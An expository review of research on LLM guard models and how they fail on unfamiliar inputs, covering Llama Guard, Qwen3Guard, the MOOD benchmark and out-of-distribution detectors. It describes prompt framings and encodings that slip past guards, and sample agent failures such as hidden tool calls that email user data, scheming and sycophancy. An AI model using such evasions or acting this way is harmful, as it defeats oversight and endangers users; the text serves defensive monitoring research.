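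Qwen3Guard caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set. But for some of the other models, most of the drop occurred because the new set contained fewer safe prompts.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Many guard models follow the design of Meta's Llama Guard. As Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard* (2023), the model receives a single text with four parts:

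- a policy, which is a numbered list of categories with descriptions of what is safe and unsafe in each
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's answers
- the conversation itself
- the required format of the verdict

The guard model then continues this text, as a chatbot would. It writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, lists the violated categories on the next line.

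Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Llama Guard has a single token for "safe" and another for "unsafe", so the probability that its output starts with "unsafe" can serve as its score.

Language models need training to classify text reliably under a policy given to them. Before this training, Llama 2 produced only malformed output when Inan and colleagues gave it the task. They then trained it on about 10,500 labeled prompts and answers. To make it follow whatever policy it receives, they randomly removed categories from the policy in some training examples. If they removed every category that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe".

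An operator can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.837 with its own policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. It rose to 0.872 when the policy also included a few examples for each category. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856.

Qwen3Guard uses the same approach with far more training data, about 1.19 million examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. An operator can treat this verdict as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Alibaba's Qwen team found examples of such content by training models on different mixes of safe and unsafe texts and looking for texts that the models classified differently.

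The choice between strict and loose mode can change test results a lot. On the public Aegis test, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's test set, its scores were 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A guard model can do badly on a test just because the people who labeled it used a different definition of unsafe.

### Young's prompts

Young used 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The public prompts seem to have included 800 harmful ones and 500 safe ones. Of the harmful prompts, 700 came from two collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. The other 100 came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of openly harmful requests.

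The "allow" column in the paper's description of the dataset sums to 610, but the printed total is 510. The results match the printed total, so Young probably left out the 100 safe prompts listed for JailbreakBench. That leaves mostly everyday conversations, which are a weak test of whether a guard blocks harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

The new set had 135 prompts that Young thought a guard should block and 10 that it should allow. More than half of the 135 presented a request as research or business. All were in English and used new framings rather than new encodings, so the study doesn't measure how guard models handle unfamiliar scripts or altered spelling.

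The table shows Young's accuracy figures for nine of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published results. They are ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the 10 new safe prompts each model got right.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public set | Accuracy, new set | Errors on safe prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public set | Harmful prompts caught, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
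| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 5.7% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 10.2% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 4.1% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
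| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

### The effect of the safe prompts

Safe prompts made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. This difference most affects the accuracy of permissive models, which get nearly all safe prompts right and most harmful ones wrong.

Over the whole test, Llama Guard 3 8B was right on 97.3% of safe prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones. If those rates had been the same in both sets, its accuracy would have been

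0.385 × 97.3% + 0.615 × 21.8% ≈ 50.8%

on the public set and

0.069 × 97.3% + 0.931 × 21.8% ≈ 27.0%

on the new one. The actual figures were 51.1% and 24.8%, so nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the different mix. The model was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, and Young describes it as the model that generalized best. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and got a third of the safe ones wrong. Its drop could also be due to chance, since the margin of error on the new set is about 8 points.

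However, the mix can't explain the results for Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the new ones, a difference far larger than the margin of error.

### Permissive and strict models

The most permissive model, a community version of Llama Guard 7B, misclassified only 0.6% of safe prompts but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones. The strictest, Llama Guard 3 1B, caught 57.6% of harmful prompts but misclassified 35.9% of safe ones.

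Young found that smaller models beat larger ones from the same family, and recommends considering them because they may generalize better. But while Llama Guard 3 1B's detection rate on harmful prompts was about 36 percentage points higher than the 8B version's, its error rate on safe prompts was also about 33 points higher. The 1B model may simply flag more prompts of both kinds, as if it had a lower threshold. A fair comparison would set both models to the same false positive rate.

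Some of the errors may be guard output that Young's software couldn't interpret, rather than wrong verdicts. The results table implies that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B failed on half of the harmful prompts, but according to the text, it let only 12.5% through. The accuracy figures probably count uninterpretable output as errors.

Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. In one case, Nemotron responded as a customer service agent and offered to process a return. An operator can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the verdict tokens instead of having the guard generate text.

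The wording of the guard's instructions also mattered for some models. Young tried seven versions on five models, and accuracy varied by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B but only 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five but had the largest drop on new prompts, which doesn't fit Young's suggestion that such stability may indicate how well a guard generalizes.

### Contamination or harder prompts?

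Qwen3Guard's drop may be due to contamination, meaning that test prompts were already in the model's training data. A contaminated model can recognize prompts it trained on without being able to judge similar new ones. Young considers this explanation possible but says the study can't prove it.

Contamination is plausible because developers often build training sets from the same public sources. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, measured the overlap between several safety datasets by finding the most similar training prompt for each test prompt. They calculated similarity as the number of words two prompts shared divided by the number of distinct words across the two. About 10% of the test prompts in AEGIS2.0, the successor to Aegis, had a similarity of at least 0.9 to a training prompt in WildGuardMix, another public collection. A guard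 trained on WildGuardMix may therefore have an unfair advantage on the AEGIS2.0 test.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Qwen3Guard was trained on Young's public prompts. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the training data for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 as in-house. It lists named datasets for WildGuard and NVIDIA's guard, so researchers could search those for the prompts.

The new prompts also seem harder. JailbreakBench prompts are open requests for harmful things, and across all ten guards the error rates for its categories were between 8.9% and 27.8%. The error rate was 76.6% for prompts framed as research and 96.8% for those framed as business. But the guards had error rates of about 55% and 57% on the two public jailbreak collections, so public prompts were not necessarily easy.

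Qwen3Guard's policy may also explain its high score on the public set. The policy has a category for prompts that try to override a model's instructions, and most of the harmful public prompts were of this kind. The model could have learned to recognize them without training on the same examples. The original Llama Guard policy has no such category, which may help explain why the community version caught so few.

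Some of the new labels are also debatable. In one prompt, a user asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and in another, a user asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. Young's error figures count prompts like these as ones a guard should block, but no category in Qwen3Guard's policy clearly covers either. Young reports that the people who labeled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards' developers may have had a different one in mind. Young also doesn't explain how the study counted "controversial" verdicts, a choice that could have changed Qwen3Guard's score considerably.

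Harder prompts and different standards could therefore explain much of the drop without contamination. A better test for contamination would compare old public prompts with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, written after the developers had collected their training data.

### Leaving topics out of training

Researchers who train their own guard can control its training data. Feng and colleagues did this in their MOOD benchmark, as did Islam and Surdeanu for individual topics. Their classifier has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen3Guard-8B. It labels each prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that led to the decision.

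One version was trained on all of WildGuardMix, and another on the same dataset without any examples about four randomly chosen topics. The table shows both versions' F1 scores on test prompts about those topics.

| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
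| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier lost almost nothing on three of the four topics. Islam and Surdeanu call the copyright result "still reasonable", but it may be worse than it looks. They refer to it as accuracy, although the table gives F1. If all the test prompts on this topic were unsafe, precision would be 1, and a recall of R would give an F1 score of

2R / (1 + R).

Recall would then have fallen from about 77% to 45%, so the classifier would have missed more than half of the copyright prompts.

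Copyright may be different because someone can ask for a copy of a novel without using threatening or criminal words. Prompts about violence or fraud probably share more words with the harmful topics that remained in training.

Another of their experiments suggests the classifier relies heavily on a few words. They trained it on AEGIS2.0, then hid the word in each test prompt that the classifier had most confidently marked as unsafe. F1 fell from 86.5 to 66.7, and hiding up to three words lowered it to 40.4. Some of this drop is appropriate, because a prompt may be harmless without its most harmful word. But an unfamiliar encoding can make every word unrecognizable while leaving the request just as harmful, so a classifier that transfers well to new topics can still fail on a new encoding.

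Changing the source of the training data also lowered the classifier's score more than removing most of the topics did. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, the classifier scored 68.7 when trained on other ToxicChat prompts and 55.3 when trained on WildGuardMix.

### Conversations from new sources

Larger guard models have the same problem with new sources. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined 32,460 conversations from nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. They relabeled every conversation under one policy with 15 harm categories, which removes some of the differences in standards between datasets. Three language models labeled each conversation, and people decided the 38% of cases where the models disagreed.

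Mo and colleagues trained several guards on 80% of the conversations from seven datasets, then tested them on the remaining 20% and on two datasets kept out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI's test set. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 91.3 on the unseen conversations from the seven training datasets, but 36.9 on the two new datasets.

F1, like precision, falls when unsafe texts are rarer. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 score of about 92 if half the texts are unsafe, but only 70 if 7% are. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe under its original labels.

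Still, Qwen3Guard's recall also fell. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that it caught at least 84% of the unsafe conversations from familiar sources, but only between 23% and 37% of those from new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, with the same training and test data, caught at least 62% of those from new sources, so Qwen3Guard's low score can't be due to the test alone.

The extra training may have made Qwen3Guard worse on these sources. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the original 8B model loose-mode F1 scores of 82.8 on ToxicChat and 81.3 on OpenAI's test set. But those scores use the old labels, so they aren't directly comparable.

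Mo and colleagues propose RouteGuard, in which one model selects which of five specialist guards should check a conversation. On the new sources, its larger version had an F1 score of 66.3, almost the same as the 66.1 of Llama Guard 3 8B. The larger RouteGuard was better at identifying the category of harm, scoring 53.0 compared with Llama Guard's 46.4.

Developers can add another specialist to RouteGuard without retraining the existing ones. But if the first model selects no specialist, the system treats the conversation as safe, so a conversation in an unfamiliar encoding could pass without any specialist checking it. Mo and colleagues did not test new languages, and their new sources were ordinary conversations.

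### The same harm in another format

A guard that checks chats may also have to check an AI agent's log or apply a policy its operator wrote. Pham and colleagues found that public guards often fail at these tasks. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 85.2 on one set of ordinary prompts but 9.8 on a set of agent logs.

Specialist guards also had trouble outside their own formats. PolicyGuard-4B, designed to find policy violations in agents' actions, scored 87.6 on a test of that task but 7.1 on ATBench, the collection of agent logs.

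The researchers trained their alternative, UniGuard, on the same cases in several formats. They started with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, kept the original prompt and answer where possible, and had a language model write versions of each case as a longer conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They used the resulting 8,482 examples to train the small Qwen3Guard further.

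The training uses contrastive learning to bring the model's representations of different versions of a case with the same label closer together, whatever their format. It also discourages the model from being more confident about one version than its results on the others justify.

Pham and colleagues evaluated the model on agent logs in a new layout and on two tests with policies that were not in its training data. The table also includes a version trained on the same examples without the two special techniques.

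| Test | Original Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Trained on the new examples only | Full UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agents and policies) | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench (custom policies) | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 |

On the first two tests, most of the improvement came from the new examples. The special techniques added another 10 to 20 points, and the model kept almost all of its ability on ordinary prompts and answers.

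The contrastive training also seems to have changed how the model represents cases. For each example, the researchers found the example in a different format with the closest representation. The two concerned the same case 2.7% of the time with the original model and 39.5% of the time with UniGuard.

Confidence training also makes UniGuard's confidence more useful on new formats. The researchers chose a confidence threshold at which the model would decide at least 80% of cases in familiar formats and leave the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the three new tests, UniGuard still decided 73% to 78% of cases. Without the confidence training, it decided only 34% to 42%, which would have left most cases for review.

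The F1 scores don't show how many safe logs UniGuard blocks. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7, about the same as UniGuard's result on ATBench. UniGuard's false positive rate would show whether it can tell safe logs from unsafe ones.

The format of the agent logs was also only partly new, because UniGuard had trained on other agent logs. When the researchers removed single-agent logs from its training, its ATBench score fell from 66.4 to 62.4, but it still trained on multi-agent logs. The researchers didn't include any versions in altered spelling or another script.

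## A controlled test: guard models trained with some failures held out

Young could not tell whether Qwen3Guard had been trained on the public test prompts, because outsiders can't inspect its training data. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), came out in May 2026. Its training set of 85,164 conversations leaves out seven kinds of failure, each of which has its own test set.

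The main guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, but on average only 31.3% of the held-out kinds. Adding two out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is rather than how unsafe, raised the average to 39.2%. But one detector also made the guard flag almost every harmless conversation in Swahili.

### The seven held-out failures

To make a guard, Feng and colleagues took a pretrained language model and trained it further to score how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. The guard reads the prompt and the answer together. The training prompts came from a public Anthropic collection, and the held-out failures were:

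- jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a harmful request
- missing tools, in which an AI agent uses a software tool it doesn't have or makes up a tool's results
- hidden tool calls, in which an agent does something extra without telling the user
- insecure code, in which the answer contains a security hole
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful goal
- extreme sycophancy, in which the model flatters the user excessively
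- controlling answers, which subtly encourage users to do things that harm them

In all of these except jailbreaks, the problem is what the model does, and the user's request may be harmless. In one test conversation, a user asks whether 17 is prime. The agent answers correctly but also sends an email with the user's data attached.

To check that the failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model compare conversations with a description of each failure. At least 92.8% of each test set matched its description, compared with at most 7.8% of the guard's training data. They attribute most of the training-data matches to mistakes by the language model. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so neither feature would have been enough to identify them.

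### How much the guard missed

Feng and colleagues chose the threshold t so that the guard flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations:

P(S(x) > t) = 0.01.

They used the same threshold for every test set. Operators face a similar constraint, because they can choose a threshold using familiar text but not text that hasn't arrived yet.

With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model, recall was 82.7% for controlling answers, 49.9% for sycophancy, 46.3% for jailbreaks and 37.1% for scheming. It was 2.8% for hidden tool calls, 0.6% for missing tools and 0.0% for insecure code. The paper's reported average of 38.8% includes the 90.8% recall for familiar unsafe conversations. The average for the seven held-out sets alone is 31.3%.

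The guard may have done well on controlling answers because they resemble the bad advice in its training data, which also appeared to contain more matches for this failure than for any other. Insecure code, by contrast, looks like ordinary programming. If no training example labels such code as unsafe, the guard has little basis for flagging it, even if it can process the code well.

A larger guard helped only a little. The average for the seven sets was 21.4% with 2 billion parameters, 31.3% with 9 billion and 32.9% with 27 billion. Commercial guards might do better on these failures because their developers train them on many more kinds of harm.

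### Perplexity

The first detector uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It depends on the probability P that the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) defines perplexity as

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)).

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

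Feng and colleagues trained a language model only on safe conversations, to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages. Conversations unlike these should have higher perplexity.

The evidence on whether perplexity measures familiarity is mixed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found a strong correlation between a statement's perplexity and how often its word sequences occurred in the model's training data. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that perplexity often failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar documents. A model trained to summarize one collection of news articles had lower perplexity on another collection than on the one it was trained on. One possible reason is that some texts are easy to predict even when they come from an unfamiliar source.

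### Mahalanobis distance

The second detector uses the guard's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a conversation. Feng and colleagues recorded the final layer's activations for safe training conversations. They then calculated the average activations μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation with activations z is

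d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

If the numbers vary independently, this means dividing each difference from the average by that number's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose the first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. A conversation that is 10 above average on only the first number has a distance of 1. If it is 10 above average on only the second, it has a distance of 10, because a difference that large is much rarer for the second number.

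This assumes that familiar conversations form a single cluster around the average. *Rainproof* (2022) criticizes that assumption for models that generate text, because their training data can form several clusters. If half the training conversations were at −5 and half at 5, the average would be 0. A new conversation at 0 would have a distance of zero, even though it resembled nothing in training.

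The detector also can't tell two kinds of text apart if they produce the same activations in the guard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that such methods test whether an input produces unusual activations, not whether it comes from a different distribution.

### Adding the scores together

Feng and colleagues combined the guard's score with a detector's score:

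S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

The weight λ is needed because the scores have different scales. Typical Mahalanobis distances were between 50 and 100, while the guard's raw scores were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They did not use any of the held-out failures to choose it.

Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold for the combined score is 2. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets −4 + 3 = −1 and passes. A disguised harmful request with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 80 gets −1 + 4 = 3, so the system flags it. But the system also flags a harmless conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 130, because −4 + 6.5 = 2.5.

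The table shows recall with Gemma 2 9B, at a false positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations. The last row excludes the familiar unsafe set. To use both detectors, Feng and colleagues rescaled the detectors' scores, averaged them, and added the average to the guard's score.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
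| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Jailbreak detection improved most, by almost 24 percentage points with both detectors. The paper's own average, which includes the familiar set, rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. The paper lists the average for the guard with Mahalanobis distance as 44.8% in one table and 43.1% in another, at the same false positive rate, so small differences between the detectors mean little.

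Feng and colleagues also looked at where each test set's activations lay in a larger guard, based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The Mahalanobis detector produced the largest relative gains on failures far from that line, such as insecure code. But the system still caught only 3.2% of insecure code, up from 0.0%.

Adding the detectors can help more than using a bigger guard. A Qwen guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7% (including the familiar set), slightly above the 36.0% for a Qwen guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector. With Gemma 2 27B, however, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%.

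Feng and colleagues suggest that their training settings may not have suited the 27B model. The rule for choosing λ could be another reason. This guard already caught 92.6% of familiar unsafe conversations, and the rule would have excluded any larger λ that lowered that rate, so the detectors may have had almost no influence on the combined score.

### How averaging hides a short anomaly

Perplexity slightly reduced recall on both kinds of tool misuse. A conversation with a bad tool call has only a few unusual tokens, which barely change the average over the whole conversation, whereas a sycophantic answer has many.

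Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. If five of them instead have a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity rises only to about 4.9. A harmless conversation in which every token has a probability of 1/6 has a perplexity of 6, so it looks more unusual than the one with five very unlikely tokens. In a conversation of only 20 tokens, five such tokens would raise the perplexity from 4 to about 28.

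Averaging activations causes a similar problem for Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. In familiar texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, one is near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average close to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them.

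Their solution is to learn which tokens to focus on. It gives each token vector zᵢ a weight proportional to

e^(β w · zᵢ),

where w is a direction that the detector learns and β controls how strongly the weights differ. With β at 0, the result is the ordinary average. With β at 1 and w at (1, 1), the first token of a familiar text gets about 98% of the weight, and the weighted average is roughly (0.96, 0.96). In an unfamiliar text, both tokens get the same weight, so the average stays at (0, 0) and the two kinds of text are now easy to separate.

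Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model trained to summarize news articles. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar articles, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector accepted 92.2% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while their detector accepted 12.9%. The improvement was much smaller for a translation model. Their detector accepted 70.4% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method. These tests used unfamiliar sources and topics, not harmful prompts.

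Feng and colleagues used a simpler alternative, the activations at the last token. In the guard, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole conversation. The guard also calculates its verdict from that token. Jailbreak recall was 64.7% with the last token's activations, compared with 51.9% when they averaged the activations over all tokens. The last token of the original Gemma model, which had no safety training, gave only 50.0%, so the guard's training seems to have made the detector more useful.

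### Why five guards were no better than one

Another way to detect unfamiliar text is to train several guards and see where they disagree. Feng and colleagues trained five and used the highest of the five scores. Average recall on the seven held-out sets fell slightly, from 31.3% to 29.5%.

The five guards gave very similar scores, so they mostly missed the same conversations. If each had missed 60% of unsafe conversations independently of the others, only about 8% (0.6⁵) would have gotten past all five. Taking the highest of the five scores can also raise the scores of safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%.

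A single classifier's uncertainty is often no better as a warning. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested simple classifiers that score a prompt by its words. These classifiers confidently labeled 72.2% of unfamiliar attacks "benign" because words missing from the training data had almost no influence on the score.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues also tested whether flagging unusual text causes false alarms. They gave the combined systems the harmless Swahili conversations on which the guard alone had raised none. The recall figures in this table are the paper's averages, which include the familiar unsafe set.

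| System | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

In the earlier example of a service with a million messages, 20,000 were harmless texts in an unfamiliar format. At these rates, the guard with Mahalanobis distance would wrongly flag 19,680 of them. With 20 examples of the format added, it would wrongly flag 1,520.

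A few examples can make this much difference because they greatly increase the variance in the direction where Swahili differs from the other conversations, even though they hardly change the average activations. Suppose the detector learned from 20,000 conversations with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and Swahili lies 100 standard deviations from the average. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the standard deviation to about 3.3, so a typical Swahili conversation is then only about 30 standard deviations away.

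This remedy requires someone to notice the false alarms, check that the text is harmless and add examples of it. That is easy for a common language but harder for a format that appears only occasionally, and the examples might not help with the next unfamiliar format.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions, not by whether it recognizes unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, the Mahalanobis detector helped on jailbreaks, because it caught many that the guard had missed, but made things worse on harmless Swahili, because the guard had already labeled all of it correctly.

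An option with smaller drawbacks was to ask another language model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and add this uncertainty to the guard's score. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall rose from 38.8% to 41.2%, and the system flagged only 1.1% of harmless Swahili. But with the smallest Qwen model, recall fell from 29.3% to 28.3%.

Many tests of unfamiliar attacks contain too little harmless text to reveal false alarms. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, the test set had 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. The best classifier's precision of 98.7% and recall of 97.5% are high, but they imply that it flagged about 3,116 attacks and about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts.

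### Harmful Swahili

MOOD contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili. The 0.0% false alarm rate could therefore mean either that the guard distinguishes safe Swahili conversations from unsafe ones or that it gives low scores to anything in Swahili.

The 20 added examples make this gap more important. Without them, the detector would probably have flagged harmful Swahili requests too, because they were in Swahili. With them, Swahili looks more familiar to the detector whatever the content, so catching harmful requests depends more on the guard. Average recall stayed at 44.8%, but none of the unsafe test sets would have shown a loss of protection in Swahili.

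In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guards on safe and unsafe prompts in Swahili and nine other African languages. For each realistic local situation, they created two safe prompts and two unsafe ones about the same subject. Native speakers labeled the prompts and checked the translations. A guard can't do well on this test by recognizing a language or a topic, because both are the same for the safe and unsafe prompts.

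Nearly half the guards had an average F1 score of 53.1 or less across the ten languages, when random guessing would score about 50. (F1 here is the mean of the scores for safe and unsafe prompts.) Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. A guard that raises few false alarms in an unfamiliar language may therefore be missing many harmful prompts.

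The prompts were not too hard to classify. An open model adapted to African languages averaged 90.6. Azime and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter classifier on prompts in these languages, and it was competitive with much larger guards. If a language has enough speakers to label examples, training the guard on both safe and unsafe text in that language is better than teaching a detector to ignore the language.

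### Unfamiliarity as the whole filter

Some researchers go further and use an out-of-distribution detector without any guard model. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, a system that learns only from safe prompts and flags anything too different from them. It converts each prompt into three embeddings and compares them with the embeddings of safe prompts.

On one collection of offensive social media posts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts. The best existing system in the comparison, Perspective API, wrongly flagged 51.7%. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions to AI assistants, so T3 could have done well by distinguishing instructions from social media posts.

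Differences between sources probably don't explain all of T3's success, because it also did well on OR-Bench, a benchmark that supplied both the safe and the harmful prompts. The safe prompts were the kind that models sometimes refuse unnecessarily. After learning from 3,500 of these safe prompts, the two versions of T3 had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.93.

On another test, T3 and every other method Ganguly and colleagues tried had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance. The test used pairs of answers from an Anthropic collection, with one answer in each pair preferred by people. They attribute the result to the preferred answers, many of which contained profanity, and argue that T3 works when the safe examples really are safe. In support, they report an AUC of 0.98 on harmful requests written to look like study questions.

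Two of T3's four measurements depend on the other prompts in the test batch. In a separate experiment without those two, the false positive rate was between 21% and 35% on four test sets, compared with less than 2% for the full system. A live service receives prompts in an unpredictable mix, so T3 may not do as well there as in these tests.

Ganguly and colleagues also report nearly constant performance across more than 14 languages. The harmful prompts covered all these languages, but the safe prompts came from a separate collection without a matching set for each language. A detector that flagged every prompt in an unfamiliar language could score just as high. MOOD's result on harmless Swahili shows that this is a real possibility.

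### More varied training data

An alternative to a detector is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the held-out sets to the training data and measuring recall on the others.

Part of any improvement could come from similarities between the sets. For example, training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, probably because both involve misused tools. To account for this, Feng and colleagues compared two arrangements for each failure. The first used six guards, each trained with one of the other six sets added, and counted a conversation as caught if any guard flagged it. The second used a single guard trained with all six sets added. If variety itself helps, the single guard should do better.

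| Failure tested | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard with all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

With Gemma 2 9B, the single guard did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, slightly better on missing tools and insecure code, and worse on the other three. Results varied between models, and scheming was the only failure on which the single guard did better with all six. On jailbreaks, the single guard based on Gemma 2 27B caught 49.4%, almost the same as the original guard's 49.5%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

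The comparison somewhat disadvantages varied data, however. Each of the six guards had a false positive rate of 1%, so together they could wrongly flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single guard flagged only 1%. With the same false positive rate as the six combined, the single guard might have matched or beaten them on more of the failures.

The single guard averaged 51.8% recall on the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. More varied training data therefore helped more overall, although the detectors helped more with jailbreaks (70.0% against 61.2%). An operator could use both methods, but Feng and colleagues did not test the combination.

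MOOD is a harder test than Fomin's main one because it holds out an entire kind of failure, although related kinds can remain in the training data. In Fomin's test, attacks of the same kind could remain in the training data from other datasets.

### Encoded prompts in the jailbreak set

Six of MOOD's seven held-out sets contain new kinds of behavior in ordinary language or code. Only the jailbreak set includes encoded prompts, and it mixes them with two other kinds. Feng and colleagues checked the set using rules that count a conversation as a jailbreak if the user encodes the request, surrounds it with irrelevant material or places it in a fictional setting. The encodings include simple ciphers, other alphabets and deliberate misspellings.

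The paper's appendix doesn't give separate results for these groups, and the overall recall of 46.3% is weak evidence of how well the guard detects encoded prompts. If half the prompts were encoded and the guard caught 90% of the others, it would have caught less than 3% of the encoded ones. But the overall recall could be the same if the guard had caught most of the encoded prompts and few of the others.

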